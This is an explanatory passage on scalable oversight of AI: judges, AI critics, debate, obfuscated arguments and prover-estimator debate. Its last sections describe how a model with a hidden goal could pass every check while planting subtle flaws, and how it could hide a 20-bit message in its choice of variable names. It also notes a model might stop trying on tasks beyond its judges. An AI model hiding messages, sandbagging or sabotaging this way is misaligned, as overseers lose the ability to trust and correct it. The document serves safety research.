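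Sometimes the model can supply the information the judge lacks. In one of Arbital's examples, a model solves a sudoku that has many solutions, but submits only part of its grid. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, so it can't easily tell whether the submitted part is valid. It can find out by asking the model for the rest of the grid.

Another example is a model that has to produce pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them. As with unsatisfiable formulas, there may be no short witness the model could supply to show that a picture contains no message.

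The judge could also inspect how the model produced its output. This is easy if the model visibly consulted a particular painting, but much harder if it memorised the painting during training. Christiano suggests training models to explain their outputs, for instance by pointing out similar training images. But an honest explanation may lower the model's reward.

### Three ways to use a more capable judge

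In the plagiarism example, the judge scores outputs, which Christiano calls direct supervision. He also considers imitation learning, in which the judge performs the task and the model learns to behave indistinguishably from the judge, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the judge's values from the judge's behaviour.

Imitation fails if the model is less skilled than the judge. Suppose the judge stacks blocks quickly and its tower stays up 99% of the time, while the model's tower always falls at that speed. The model should stack slowly, but the judge never demonstrates this. Copying also remains a problem when the task is to make pictures. A second network has to distinguish the model's pictures from the judge's, and it may not detect that one is derivative. The network also can't be shown how each picture was made, since that would reveal who made it.

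Inverse reinforcement learning has trouble inferring how the judge would make choices it never faces. If the judge always builds towers that are both tall and stable, its behaviour doesn't show which quality matters more. A learned reward function must also score the model's outputs, so it has the same problem as a direct judge with too little information. Christiano therefore thought direct supervision was more promising, unless someone could find a better way to represent the judge's values.

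### Help from critics

Leike is more optimistic about direct supervision. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and buyers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He accepts that there are exceptions in cryptography but believes the principle holds for academic research, including AI alignment research.

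These examples show that people can often compare results, but people may still miss important flaws, as Wentworth argued about household goods. Leike's answer is to give human judges an AI critic. He describes an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries, with or without critiques written by a language model. The summaries were written by a model, by people, or by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw. The critiques helped people find more flaws in all three kinds, although Leike called the effect fairly subtle at that stage.

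He also proposes a way to test such help on tasks that people can't evaluate alone. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a planted flaw. They show each evaluator one version at random, with or without an AI assistant, and ask whether it contains a flaw. They can check the evaluator's judgment because they know which version has the planted flaw. An audience member pointed out that an assistant might detect signs of editing instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this would be hard to rule out.

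People can train an assistant on tasks they can judge, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat. Leike thinks a central unsolved problem is knowing when to trust each assistant. A model might recognise when a task is beyond its judges and stop trying to do it properly. Critics also need a judge who can tell real flaws from invented ones, or training will reward them for convincing accusations even if they are false.

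### What debate adds

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. They compared it with ordinary checking by treating the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a judge can verify "yes" answers to problems in NP if one model supplies a witness. If two models debate optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

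The three-variable formula from earlier shows how this works:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

One debater claims that there is a value of x₁ such that, whatever x₂ is, some value of x₃ makes the formula true. This debater picks x₁, the opponent picks x₂, and the first debater then picks x₃. If x₁ is true, the opponent makes x₂ true, and the last two clauses require opposite values of x₃. If x₁ is false, the opponent makes x₂ false, and the first clause fails. The opponent can always win, so the claim is false, although the formula has solutions.

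The judge only has to check the final assignment. Without an opponent, someone defending a claim of this kind might have to cover every possible reply. With 100 variables, half of them chosen by the opponent, there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of replies. In debate, the opponent picks the replies most likely to expose a mistake, and the judge sees only those.

The result depends on optimal play, which may take exponential time to find. It shows that a limited judge need not be the bottleneck, but it doesn't guarantee that real models will argue well enough for the correct answer to win.

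Beth Barnes described a more specific difficulty in 2020, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater can argue for a false claim in many steps, one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. Suppose a debater argues that a 2,000-digit number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 100 ranges and claiming that each range contains none. An opponent with an efficient primality test knows that the number is composite, but would have to find a factor to show which of the 100 claims is false. If the opponent picks a range at random, it will usually contain no factor, and a judge who checks it will side with the dishonest debater.

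Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. The prover breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover can then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of about 99% even if it can't identify the false one. If the prover can't identify it either, it has no good way to show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

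They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion. The factoring argument isn't stable, because its conclusion needs all 100 claims to be true, and a 1% doubt about each adds up to serious doubt about the whole. The stability requirement could also exclude a true claim if every available argument for it is this fragile.

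### Which correct output the model gives

A perfect judge still leaves the model free to choose among correct outputs. In *Unexploitable search*, Jacob Pfau and Irving consider how a model with a hidden goal could use this freedom. The model could write code that passes every check but makes a later attack easier, or give research advice that is sound in each case but steers a project in a harmful direction.

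They describe the model as maximising a secret reward while keeping its visible reward close to the best it can achieve. The model's choice of output can also carry hidden information. A program with 20 places where either of two variable names would work has about a million equally correct versions, enough to encode a 20-bit message.

Choosing at random among correct outputs would remove this freedom. One standard method is to accept only outputs that satisfy a randomly chosen condition, which a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all outputs meet. But a long program may have thousands of free choices, and finding a version that meets the condition would then take an impossible number of attempts. Pfau and Irving instead propose a game between two models, Alice and Bob:

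1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the classifier doesn't label Alice's output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce another output that scores about as well and doesn't have the label.

Suppose there are four equally good outputs. If Alice always gives the same one, Bob can label it evil, offer another and win every time. If she picks one of the four at random, with equal probability, and Bob labels one, he wins only a quarter of the time. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is therefore to pick in this way from all high-scoring outputs.

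Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, such as the same program without a subtle flaw. Under this assumption, choosing evenly makes at least half of Alice's outputs good, but it doesn't make every output safe. They hope to make the game practical by restricting Bob to classifiers that a short prompt can describe, so that he can ignore harmless choices such as variable names.

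One commenter objects that Bob could just as easily label good behaviour evil, which would push a well-behaved Alice towards bad outputs half the time. The reply is that bad outputs should usually be a small minority of the high-scoring outputs, so an Alice who chooses evenly among the high-scoring outputs would already behave well nearly all the time. The commenter would rather penalise a model for departing from how a careful person would continue the work. That could limit the model to human ability, and it requires capable people to imitate.

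The commenter also questions the example of research advice. If a judge would recognise an important omission once someone mentioned it, a judge comparing two pieces of advice would reward the one that mentions it. On this view, the game matters mainly for flaws that the judge can't recognise even with a good explanation. Pfau and Irving's proposal has no experimental results yet. One test suggested in the comments is to train a model to write code with security holes, then check whether playing the game returns the rate of holes to normal.
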